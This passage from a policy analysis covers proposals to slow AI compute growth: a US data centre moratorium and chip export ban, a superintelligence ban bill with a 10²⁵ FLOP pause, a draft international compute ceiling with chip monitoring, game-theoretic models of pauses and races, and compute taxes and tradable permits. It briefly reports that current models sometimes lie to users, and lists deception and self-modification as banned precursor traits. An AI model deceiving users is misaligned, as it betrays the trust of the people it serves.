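A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions. They would mainly change what happens when Congress can't agree. If Congress fails to pass rules for AI, building now continues, but under the bill it would stay frozen, so the industry would have a strong reason to want a compromise. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, sees this default as the bill's worst flaw. He expects the halt to last a very long time because Congress has trouble passing even a budget.

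The Department of Energy could use subpoenas and inspections to check compliance, and could make future permits conditional on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. The department would also publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's energy use, water use, emissions, jobs and "financial vehicles". The information on financial vehicles could reveal some of the off-balance-sheet arrangements that outsiders now reconstruct from company filings. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or the share of their time used for training.

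### The ban on exporting chips

Many developers responded to Singapore's halt by building in Johor. The Sanders bill would make a similar move much harder, because it would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that combine government approval of AI products, wealth sharing and union labour for data centres, so the ban would at first apply to Britain and Japan as well as China.

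Lacalle reports that 78% of the AI compute acquired worldwide in the first half of 2026 went to the United States. By freezing construction there and banning exports, the bill would stop most of the world's growth in AI compute, at least until other countries found different suppliers. Chinese chip makers would not be subject to the ban and could win customers that American companies had to turn away.

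Training runs could still grow for a while. A developer that raised the share of its chips used for its largest run from 10% to 50% could give that run five times as much compute. If AI compute would otherwise have grown 3.4-fold a year, this would make up for about 16 months of lost growth. The developer would have to give up many of its experiments or customers, so few would do this unless they thought a better model was worth it.

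*The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) predicts that scarcity would have the opposite effect. MacCarthy and Klaus think developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each spends heavily on training because its rivals do. If new data centres became scarce, training would cost more and a rival would be less likely to produce a model that took away customers. Developers could then use more of their chips to serve paying users. That is plausible for a developer short of money, but one that already owns a lot of chips might train a larger model because its rivals could no longer catch up.

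### Prospects after the November 2026 election

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and data centres were a prominent issue in the campaign. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that voters supported restrictions or bans in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Within days of the election, Sanders called for a national moratorium, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

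The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) counted nine cosponsors in the House in June. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also backs a national moratorium. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that at a press conference on 17 November, Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee and an original cosponsor, urged Congress to pass the bill. But the party is divided. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) quotes two Democratic senators who oppose the idea: John Fetterman called it "China First", and Mark Warner called it "idiocy".

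On 11 November, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a national moratorium. He listed it among things the Senate should do in the six weeks before Republicans lost their majority. His spokesman said the halt should last until Congress guaranteed that electricity rates would not rise, according to a Washington Examiner article reproduced on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. This condition is much easier to meet than those in the Sanders bill and is unrelated to the safety of AI models. If Congress met it by making data centres pay for their own power, training could resume at full speed.

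The Sanders bill would struggle to pass the Senate even if Democrats were united. They will have 56 seats in the new Senate, according to the partisan outlet American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). With all their votes and Hawley's, the bill would have 57, three short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. President Trump would very probably veto it. Before the election he urged communities to "let Data Reign" and said that China could not be happier with the movement against data centres, according to The Pulse of NH's *'Let Data Reign'*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators if all of them vote. A national halt before Trump's term ends in January 2029 is therefore unlikely.

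Narrower bills have better chances, but most would do little to slow training:

- **The Ratepayer Protection Act** would require state regulators to consider charging large users for the grid upgrades they need. It passed the House by 417 to 3 but failed in the Senate on 30 September, when 57 senators voted for it and it needed 60. Democrats wanted a mandatory charge, as the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026) reports.
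- **The GRID Savings Act** would make data centres of at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause.
- **The GRID Act**, by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would keep new sites of at least 20 megawatts off the grid, so they would need their own power.
- **The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act** would make large data centres pay more for grid upgrades but would also speed up approval of power plants and transmission lines. Trump supports it. The investment firm TD Cowen lowered its chance of passing from 40% to 25% after the election, according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*.
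- **Bills on public land** would stop data centres from using federal sites to avoid local bans. Maxine Dexter introduced one on 11 November, Rashida Tlaib plans to revive another, and Senator Catherine Cortez Masto is working on a third.

Extra power infrastructure makes up only about 5% of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's training campus, so a new charge that doubled the cost of that infrastructure would raise the total by only about 5%. The GRID Act might slow some projects, but it would favour companies that can afford their own generators, as in Ireland and Texas.

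States could have more influence than Congress in the next two years. New York's governor imposed a statewide moratorium in July, according to Semafor's *Republican senator rails against AI data centers*. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month halt for sites of 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed it in April. CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans* cites a UBS estimate that construction pauses could put 30% of expected US capacity additions in 2028 at risk. If US compute would otherwise grow 3.4-fold that year, losing the full 30% would reduce the growth to about 2.7-fold. This would delay growth by a little over two months, or less if developers moved some projects to other states.

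### Time, growth and competition with China

Sanders mainly argues that a halt would provide "time to figure out how to ensure that AI is safe and effective". His argument is strongest for future models, because lawmakers could write rules before companies built the data centres to train them. It is much weaker for existing harms. Ocasio-Cortez also cites surveillance and sexual deepfakes, but people can already produce deepfakes with existing models and chips.

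A national halt would also apply to every American developer at once. The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, as saying he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. If rivalry is driving the spending, a common rule could slow it when no company dares to slow down alone. MacCarthy and Klaus give the example of an industry that plans 1,000 new data centres but can support only 100, where stopping the other 900 would prevent a glut. However, the Sanders bill would stop the 100 useful ones too, and officials would not have to identify them.

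Other supporters worry mostly about the effects on places where companies build. Ruddock (2025) writes in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* that Meta's data centre in Newton County, Georgia, reportedly uses about 10% of the county's daily water supply. Car crashes rose by 600% in a small town near Meta's construction site in Louisiana. These are good reasons for local limits but do not clearly justify a national halt, which would also block projects that local people want. Maine's governor vetoed the state's halt after lawmakers refused to exempt the town of Jay, whose board had approved a data centre at an old mill (Common Dreams, *Maine Lawmakers Fail to Override Mills' Data Center Ban Veto*).

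Opponents say a halt would cost jobs, local taxes and economic growth. Reason quotes a Cato Institute policy researcher who notes that tax revenue from data centres helped Loudoun County, Virginia, reduce its car tax. The magazine also points out that many Americans own shares in AI companies through their retirement accounts. These shareholders would bear some of the loss from a halt even if it prevented a larger crash later.

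The argument about China depends almost entirely on how long the halt lasts. According to Lacalle, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. He argues that how fast each country adds compute matters more than how much it has now. China's industry ministry says the country's AI computing capacity rose by 146% in a year. If that growth continued while American capacity stood still, China would catch up in a little over two years. After six months, though, it would have less than a quarter of the American total.

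China may need more than two years to catch up, because its shortage of advanced chips could make 146% growth hard to sustain. Its total data centre power is growing much more slowly, from 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to an expected 40 at the end of 2026. At that rate of 25% a year, China would need nearly nine years to catch up. A six-month halt would therefore pose little risk to the American lead, but the halt in the Sanders bill has no fixed term.

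### Why AI shares fell in November

AI shares fell sharply after the election, and Trump blamed the Democrats' victory. MacCarthy and Klaus call this a "rewriting of history", because the shares had started to fall weeks earlier over doubts about revenue. The Nasdaq Composite index reached a record on 6 October, and these were its main moves afterwards:

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Explanation given in news reports |
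|---|---|---|
| 16 October | −2.1% | Debt at AI companies |
| 22 October | −2.6% | The cost of new infrastructure |
| 30 October | −2.9% | Weak company results and heavy spending |
| 3 November | | Midterm elections |
| 4 November | Rose | Relief at a clear election result |
| 5 November | −5.5% | Expected limits on data centres |
| 20 November | More than −5% | No agreed cause |

Before the vote, most reports blamed the fall in tech shares on the cost of the build-out. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* reported that shares in CoreWeave, a heavily indebted neocloud, fell about 24% in the week to 16 October. The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* describes a fall of nearly 7% in Meta's shares the following week, after the company raised its spending forecast. On 29 October, Alphabet's shares had their largest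 one-day percentage fall ever, after disappointing advertising results and a sharp rise in its cash use, according to The Korea Times' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026). Rising interest rates had also made borrowing for data centres more expensive.

By 30 October, the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its record, as National Herald's *Nasdaq slides as tech earnings deepen doubts over AI spending returns* reports. On 20 November it was about 20% below. Nearly two-fifths of the fall therefore came before anyone knew the election result, so the result cannot have started the decline. Investors may have expected a Democratic victory, though, so some of the October fall could still reflect fear of regulation.

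The election may still have had an effect. The fall on 5 November came two days after the vote and was almost twice as large as any of the October falls in the table. KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributes it to fears that Congress and the states would restrict data centres. Shares in companies that depended on construction fell furthest. CoreWeave fell by about 11% and the data centre operator Applied Digital by more than 15%, while Alphabet fell by only 1.5%.

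But CoreWeave and chip makers had also been among the biggest losers in October, when investors were mainly concerned about debt and revenue. Either debt worries or fear of regulation would hurt a company that borrows heavily to build data centres, so the pattern of losses does not show which caused the fall. The delay also weakens the regulatory explanation. Investors knew the main result on 4 November, yet the broad market rose that day, and no government imposed new restrictions before the next day's fall, as IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion* (2026) points out. Investors may have needed a day to think about what the result meant for AI, though.

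Share movements on 4 November may be the best clue to the cause of the fall. *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026) reports that chip makers and neoclouds fell that day, but the hyperscalers' shares held up because investors hoped slower construction would rein in their spending. If so, investors expected the election to slow building and also thought the hyperscalers were spending too much, and both explanations for the fall would be partly right. Martin, in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, similarly treats politics as a possible trigger for a fall whose deeper causes were debt, doubtful revenue and circular financing.

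The fall on 20 November is even harder to explain by the election alone. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) lists higher interest rates and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, alongside the Democrats' victory. Nvidia had reported strong results three days earlier. Hindustan Times' *How much more air can come out of the AI trade?* calls the immediate cause "murky" and says the deeper cause is doubt about who will make money from AI. It notes that Nvidia's shares had fallen to less than nine times expected earnings. This low price suggests investors doubted the earnings would last, but expected limits on data centres could also have caused that doubt.

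Researchers could test the regulatory explanation by comparing similar companies that planned to build in different states. If fear of regulation drove the fall on 5 November, companies planning to build in states such as Texas that elected critics of data centres should have lost more value than those building elsewhere. The comparison would have to adjust for debt, since heavily indebted companies were losing value anyway.

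If investors were reacting to expected regulation, the prospect of a halt can help slow the build-out by making it harder for neoclouds to raise money, even though the Sanders bill has almost no chance of becoming law soon. If they were reacting to weak revenue, the market had already begun to restrain these companies without any action by Congress.

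## Legal ceilings on training compute

During a construction halt, a developer could still devote more of its installed chips to its largest training run. A compute ceiling would forbid any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. This is stricter than the EU's threshold, which only requires notification.

Two recent proposals include a legal ceiling on training compute. One is a bill in the US Congress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the other, a draft agreement between states in a coalition that would be led by the United States and China. Both aim to stop dangerous models, but they would also remove one of the main reasons for building the largest clusters.

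### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also set a temporary compute ceiling by pausing work on "advanced" AI systems, which the sponsors' summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

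That level is far below the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 77 models would exceed it by the end of 2026. About 1,600 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed could do 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. At the price Scher and colleagues give, those chips would have cost around $50 million in 2025, so the pause would affect many companies much smaller than the hyperscalers.

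The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Ending the halt in Sanders's data centre bill would require further laws from Congress, but the president would largely decide when this pause ended. A president could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and approving lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The Senate would have some influence because it confirms the heads of Cabinet departments, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the new department as Cabinet-level.

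It is hard to guess how long setting up the AI department would take. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but mostly by absorbing existing agencies. If the AI department took 18 months and the world's AI compute kept growing 3.4-fold a year, developers would have about six times as much compute at the end of the pause as at the start. The first training runs after the pause could be much larger than the last ones before it, unless the new rules prevented that.

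After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The 10²⁵ figure would thus become a licensing threshold instead of a ceiling.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This ban could matter more than the compute figure, depending on how officials interpret it. Scher and colleagues note that current models sometimes lie to users despite developers' efforts, so a literal reading might cover products already on sale. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that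 the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office says that individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years and that companies would face a "corporate death penalty". It compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers and outside individuals who break the law recklessly. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with the violation. Sanders's data centre bill, by contrast, sets no fines.

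Forfeiture might affect investment more than the prison terms would. If it extended to chips, a bank that lent to a cloud company with its chips as collateral would have to care what the company's customers were training, because the bank could lose the chips over one illegal run.

The bill is still in committee and, like the data centre bill, will lapse in early January. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it, but it was unlikely to pass from the start, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. A new version would face the same obstacles as the data centre bill in the Senate and from Trump, who said in the week the current bill was introduced that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory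 American pause without an international agreement.

### A ceiling for every country

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute partly share this objection. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Their draft therefore aims for nearly worldwide membership, with the United States and China as the first members of an Executive Council. They want the council to stay small so that it can change the rules quickly.

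The draft allows training runs below 10²² FLOP without approval, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and bans anything larger. This ceiling is a tenth of the American one and below the compute used to train several existing models, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). People could go on using such models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do enormous harm.

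The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total capacity, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their 8-bit speed, they would take about two and a half years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only nine days to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP. The chip limit therefore protects the ceiling much better than the lower threshold. For small runs, the coalition would have to rely mostly on owners asking for approval as the rules require.

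### Finding the chips and watching them

To verify compliance, the coalition would first have to locate existing chips. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and open sources such as satellite images. New chips should be easier to track, since only a few companies can make them.

The coalition would then check what the chips were doing, starting with whether they were serving users or training a new model. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of this checking, which would allow more kinds of safe use with fewer inspections. Because the United States and China don't trust each other, each would also keep its own means of checking.

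The first step looks hardest. Suppose inspectors found 99% of the 4.5 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI had not traced to their owners. If the remaining 45,000 were about as fast as H100s, someone who connected them in one place could do about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, 280 times the ceiling. Governments can demand sales records that Epoch AI has never seen, so they should be able to trace more chips than it has. But with a ceiling this low, they would have to find nearly all of them.

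A country that broke the agreement could face sanctions and visa bans and lose access to chips and chip-making equipment. As a last resort, other members could disrupt the forbidden project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections might leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### What a ceiling would do to investment

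At 40% of full speed, the site described earlier, with 100,000 chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would reach the American ceiling in less than three days and the international one in about seven hours. A developer that had planned to use the whole site for a 90-day run could not legally do so.

The owner could still use the chips to serve customers or run small experiments. It could also train many separate models just below the ceiling, because a ceiling limits each run, whereas tradable permits could limit the total. But the owner would need enough customers for these other uses. Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus must bring in about $3.24 billion a year under the earlier payback assumptions. Suppose the owner had expected 40% of this to come from large training runs, and after the ceiling could rent out only half of that capacity to other customers at the same price. Revenue would fall short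 by about $650 million a year. A company that foresaw this would not build the campus, but one that had already built it would probably keep it running, because it would already have spent most of the money.

The loss might be smaller and shorter across the industry than in this example. If Kumar and Manning's figures still hold, the largest models take about 36% of the world's AI compute (90% of the 40% used for training), and a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would free at most that much for other work. If other uses kept growing 3.4-fold a year, they would take up all the freed chips in a little over four months. Companies would then have as much reason as before to build for their users.

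However, user demand might fall if models stopped improving. A ceiling would also weaken the rivalry that drives runaway investment, because a company that builds for fear of a competitor's larger model would have less to fear while the ceiling held. Developers could still compete in other ways, such as using more computation for each answer from existing models, which takes more chips but doesn't count as training. A ceiling could therefore restrain training while a construction boom continued. That would satisfy many people who fear the models but do little to relieve local electricity shortages.

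### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

Better training methods would erode a ceiling just as they erode reporting thresholds. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, the compute needed after t years is:

Compute needed = compute needed today ÷ rᵗ

If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take a ninth of that, about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in two years. About a month later, it would fit under the international ceiling. By then, a developer who obeyed the American ceiling could also match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models. At this rate, setting the ceiling ten times lower delays a given capability by only about 25 months.

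The threefold rate is an estimate, and the delay depends heavily on it. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today:

| Yearly improvement | After two years | After three years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 4 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²² | 1.4 years |

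Regulators could lower the ceiling every year to keep pace, and the draft agreement allows its members to change the thresholds. But regulators would have to estimate the rate of improvement, and after three years a ceiling based on fivefold annual improvement would be about 16 times lower than one based on twofold. A falling ceiling would also cover more organisations. About 180 H100s, worth less than $6 million at 2025 prices, could exceed 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and many small companies and universities could afford them.

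The ceiling itself might change how fast methods improve. Some improvements may show a benefit only in large runs, so banning those runs could slow progress. The ceiling could also speed progress up, because better methods would be the only legal way to get a better model.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. Their draft would ban algorithmic research that advances towards superintelligence, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. This is probably the most intrusive part of the plan and the hardest to enforce, since a new idea leaves far less physical evidence than a data centre. The American bill's pause appears to allow such research if the developer tests its ideas on models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

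### Gan's model of a pause between rivals

A pause can weaken even if training methods stand still, because the countries taking part keep installing chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how this would affect an agreement between a leading country and a follower. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The main assumptions in the example are:

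- The follower starts six months behind the leader.
- If the leader stopped and the follower did not, the follower would catch up in 12 months.
- Compute doubles every six months, even during a pause.
- Four times as much research compute makes research only twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year.
- The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes about 11% of the gap each month.

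The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of the United States and China. Gan chose other values to fit these two figures.

At first, the gap is about 0.058 on the capability scale. Learning from the leader closes it by 0.0062 a month, and the follower's own research closes it by another 0.0014. At that rate, the follower would catch up in less than eight months, but it takes 12 because there is less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. A country that paused alone would therefore have more time than its six-month lead suggests, but it might not make the world safer. When Gan let the follower keep racing, two domestic rules that slowed the leader lowered the leader's risk of causing a catastrophe but raised the risk for the world.

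If both countries agree to pause, the capability gap stays the same, but compute keeps growing. After 24 months, research capacity has quadrupled, and a follower that secretly resumed work could catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The leader would have less than half as long to discover the breach and respond.

A shorter response time means that the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, and neither will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring reaches that limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Until then, both countries can gain from keeping the agreement. The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the terms:

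| Terms of the agreement | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| Original example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries also commit to matching safety research and verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

The exact months deserve little weight. Gan assumes how much each country values control, safety and lower costs, and part of the gain from cooperation comes from avoiding a catastrophe assumed to have a 75% probability if development continues at full speed. A government that thought the risk was much lower would pay less for monitoring. Gan also fixes the follower's time to respond to a breach by the leader at 12 months. If that time shrank as well, cooperation could end sooner. The monitoring costs exclude any harm from letting a rival inspect secret facilities. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists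 whom Gan cites, consider that harm the main reason arms control is rare. Even when cooperation would benefit both countries, they may still race in the model.

The basic mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it is a problem for long pauses. The AI Futures Project's own plan has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. If compute grew throughout a five-year pause as it does in the example, the catch-up time under Gan's equations would be only about one month by the end.

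How quickly a follower could catch up also depends on the balance of compute between the two countries. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, even if its models were still six months behind. A construction halt in the United States alone could therefore make an agreement with China harder to keep if it let China close the compute gap. A halt in both countries would help, because the response time would stop shrinking without new chips.

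## Taxes and tradable permits on compute

A compute ceiling bans a developer from training a model above the limit, while a tax, or a system of permits that companies buy and sell, lets it go ahead if it is willing to pay. The argument for putting a price on compute is that a company spending to beat its rivals ignores the losses and risks it imposes on everyone else.

### Why rivals may spend too much

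Suppose three developers compete for a market worth $90 billion, each with a one-in-three chance of winning it. If one of them spends another $10 billion on compute, its chance rises to one in two and each rival's falls to one in four. Its expected winnings rise from $30 billion to $45 billion, so the spending looks worthwhile. But the market is no larger, and each rival's expected winnings have fallen by $7.5 billion. The rivals therefore have good reason to spend $10 billion too, and once they have, all three are back at one in three and each is $10 billion poorer.

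A tax could prevent this only if it exceeded 50%, because the first developer gains $15 billion from $10 billion of spending. At 20%, the extra compute would cost $12 billion and would still be worth buying.

The example leaves out the gains to customers, who may benefit a lot from better models, and to other companies, which may copy the winner's ideas. If those gains are large enough, rivals in a race can spend too little rather than too much.

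The argument gets stronger if a new model could also do great harm. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to release an AI that can do all human cognitive work. The model is about when to release a system, not how much compute to buy, but similar reasoning applies to spending that brings the release closer. Let V be the value of the system, I the cost of releasing it, p the probability that it is safe, and D the damage that each player suffers if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

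Leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: −(1 − p)D

The expected damage is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I ÷ p, however large D is.

If the cost is $100 billion, the chance of safety is 80% and the damage to each player is $1 trillion, a player would rather lead once the system is worth $125 billion. The system would have to be worth $375 billion to also cover that player's expected damage, and $625 billion to cover both players' expected damage. Doubling the damage to each player raises the last two figures to $625 billion and $1,125 billion but leaves the first unchanged.

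This result assumes that if one player waits, the other will release an equally risky system. If both might wait, each would compare releasing its system with a world in which no disaster happens, and D would matter again. Tan cites a model by Abraham and colleagues in which the players choose before the race begins and can cooperate if the damage is large enough.

Tan's remedies are to penalize unsafe release and to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, either a $2 trillion penalty or a 40% share would raise the release threshold to the socially best level of $625 billion. A tax on the $100 billion investment would have to be 400% to do the same, and a 20% tax would raise the threshold only to $150 billion.

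Gan, the economist who modelled a pause between two countries, has also modelled a race between three companies in the same country. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a company accepts it. The minimum reduction is:

Racing company: Nr + κ(N − 1)s

One rule for all companies: r

N is the number of companies (three), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), s is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize (half), and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds (0.075). With these values, a racing company accepts a month's delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole race) by about 0.083, whereas under a common rule a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the delay.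 When the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a cut of 0.083 lowers it by about two percentage points. Racing companies cross the capability scale from Gan's earlier model in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under the common rule.

Most of these numbers are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research and sets κ to match. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. With two companies instead of three, the research share falls from 50% to 11%.

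The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Each company bears only part of the risk it adds but keeps the full benefit of arriving early, so it goes faster than a common rule would allow. This holds only if delay makes development safer. If safety research achieved nothing in the extra months, a common rule would not require companies to slow down. As in the two-country model, compute grows at a fixed rate whatever the companies do, so the model can explain only how they use their chips, not how many they buy.

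Gan's equations still give a rough idea of how high a tax would have to be. At the pace of the common rule, a company that arrived a month earlier than its rivals would raise its expected payoff by about 2.7%. If that payoff were $1 trillion, a tax would have to cost the company about $27 billion for each month gained to offset the gain.

### Taxing chips, electricity or tokens

Electricity is the easiest of these to tax because utilities already measure it. Faivre and Cen report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They expect such taxes to encourage more efficient training and cooling, but not necessarily to reduce the number of data centres.

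An electricity tax would add little to the cost of an AI data centre. A 2024 proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin would charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. If Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus ran at 70% of its capacity, it would pay about $64 million a year, or 2% of the $3.24 billion in annual revenue it needs under the earlier payback assumptions. A 20% tax on its $5.6 billion of computing equipment would raise that required revenue by about $336 million a year, or 10%.

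A token tax would apply when customers pay for a model's answers. It would not apply to most training, since training itself generates no sales. It could even make training more attractive relative to serving customers, because using the same chips for training would incur no tax.

The main federal bill is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in August 2026. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that AI companies would pay a tax based on tokens or revenue, whichever came to more, and that the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. The rate would start low and rise with unemployment.

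Tying the tax to unemployment could work badly in an investment boom. While construction and share prices were rising, unemployment would probably be low, and so would the tax. If the boom ended in a recession, the rate would rise just as AI companies were cutting their spending.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would instead take a one-time tax from large AI companies in the form of shares. The tax would transfer wealth to the public, but it would not make additional chips more expensive for a company, because the amount would not depend on later purchases.

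A tax has one legal advantage over a construction halt. As Faivre and Cen point out, Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. From January, the Democrats will have enough senators to pass a tax this way but not a halt, though President Trump could veto either. A permit system that gave away its permits would raise no revenue, so it probably wouldn't qualify for reconciliation.

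### How falling prices offset a tax

If compute gets 30% cheaper each year, a 20% tax on it is offset when:

1.2 × 0.7ᵗ = 1

t = ln 1.2 ÷ ln (1 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.51 years

After about six months, developers would pay the same price, including the tax, as before the tax began. To keep the price at that level, the government would have to raise the tax to 43% after one year, 104% after two and 192% after three.

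The 30% rate is only an illustration. In the Federal Reserve data, the price of a given computing speed fell by about 12% a year between Nvidia's H100 and its B300, assuming the chips are roughly three years apart. At that rate, falling prices would take about 17 months to offset the tax.

The tax would still have some effect after that, because compute would have been even cheaper without it. A developer with a fixed budget would get 17% less compute for as long as the tax lasted. But if the developer's compute would otherwise grow 3.4-fold a year, the tax would delay that growth by less than two months.

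### Permits that companies can trade

Under a cap with tradable permits, a government decides how much compute developers may use in total, issues permits for that amount, and lets developers trade them. If developers want to use 100 units and the government issues 80 permits, the price of a permit rises until the developers with the least valuable plans give up 20 units. Unlike Lord Dalhousie's railway board, the government doesn't have to judge which projects are worthwhile. The permit price would also help the government detect a surge, because it would rise as soon as developers wanted more compute.

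Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a version that covers only inference, because they think a limit on training would harm research. Each company would get free permits for energy according to this formula:

Permits = computation × allowed energy per operation × adjustment factor

For example, a company that performs 10²⁷ FLOP a year, with an allowance of 10⁻¹² joules per operation and an adjustment factor of 1, gets permits for 10¹⁵ joules, or about 280 gigawatt-hours. If its chips need 20% less energy than the allowance, it can sell a fifth of its permits. A company whose chips need more energy than the allowance has to buy extra permits.

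In their mathematical model, a company chooses its computation x by weighing better performance against cost:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

Here a is the ordinary cost of an operation, b is the price of a permit for it, and k measures how quickly more computation reduces an AI model's errors. If permits add 20% to the cost, computation falls by 9% when k is 1 and by 15% when k is 0.1. A tax equal to b would have the same effect, so the model does not show that permits work better than a tax.

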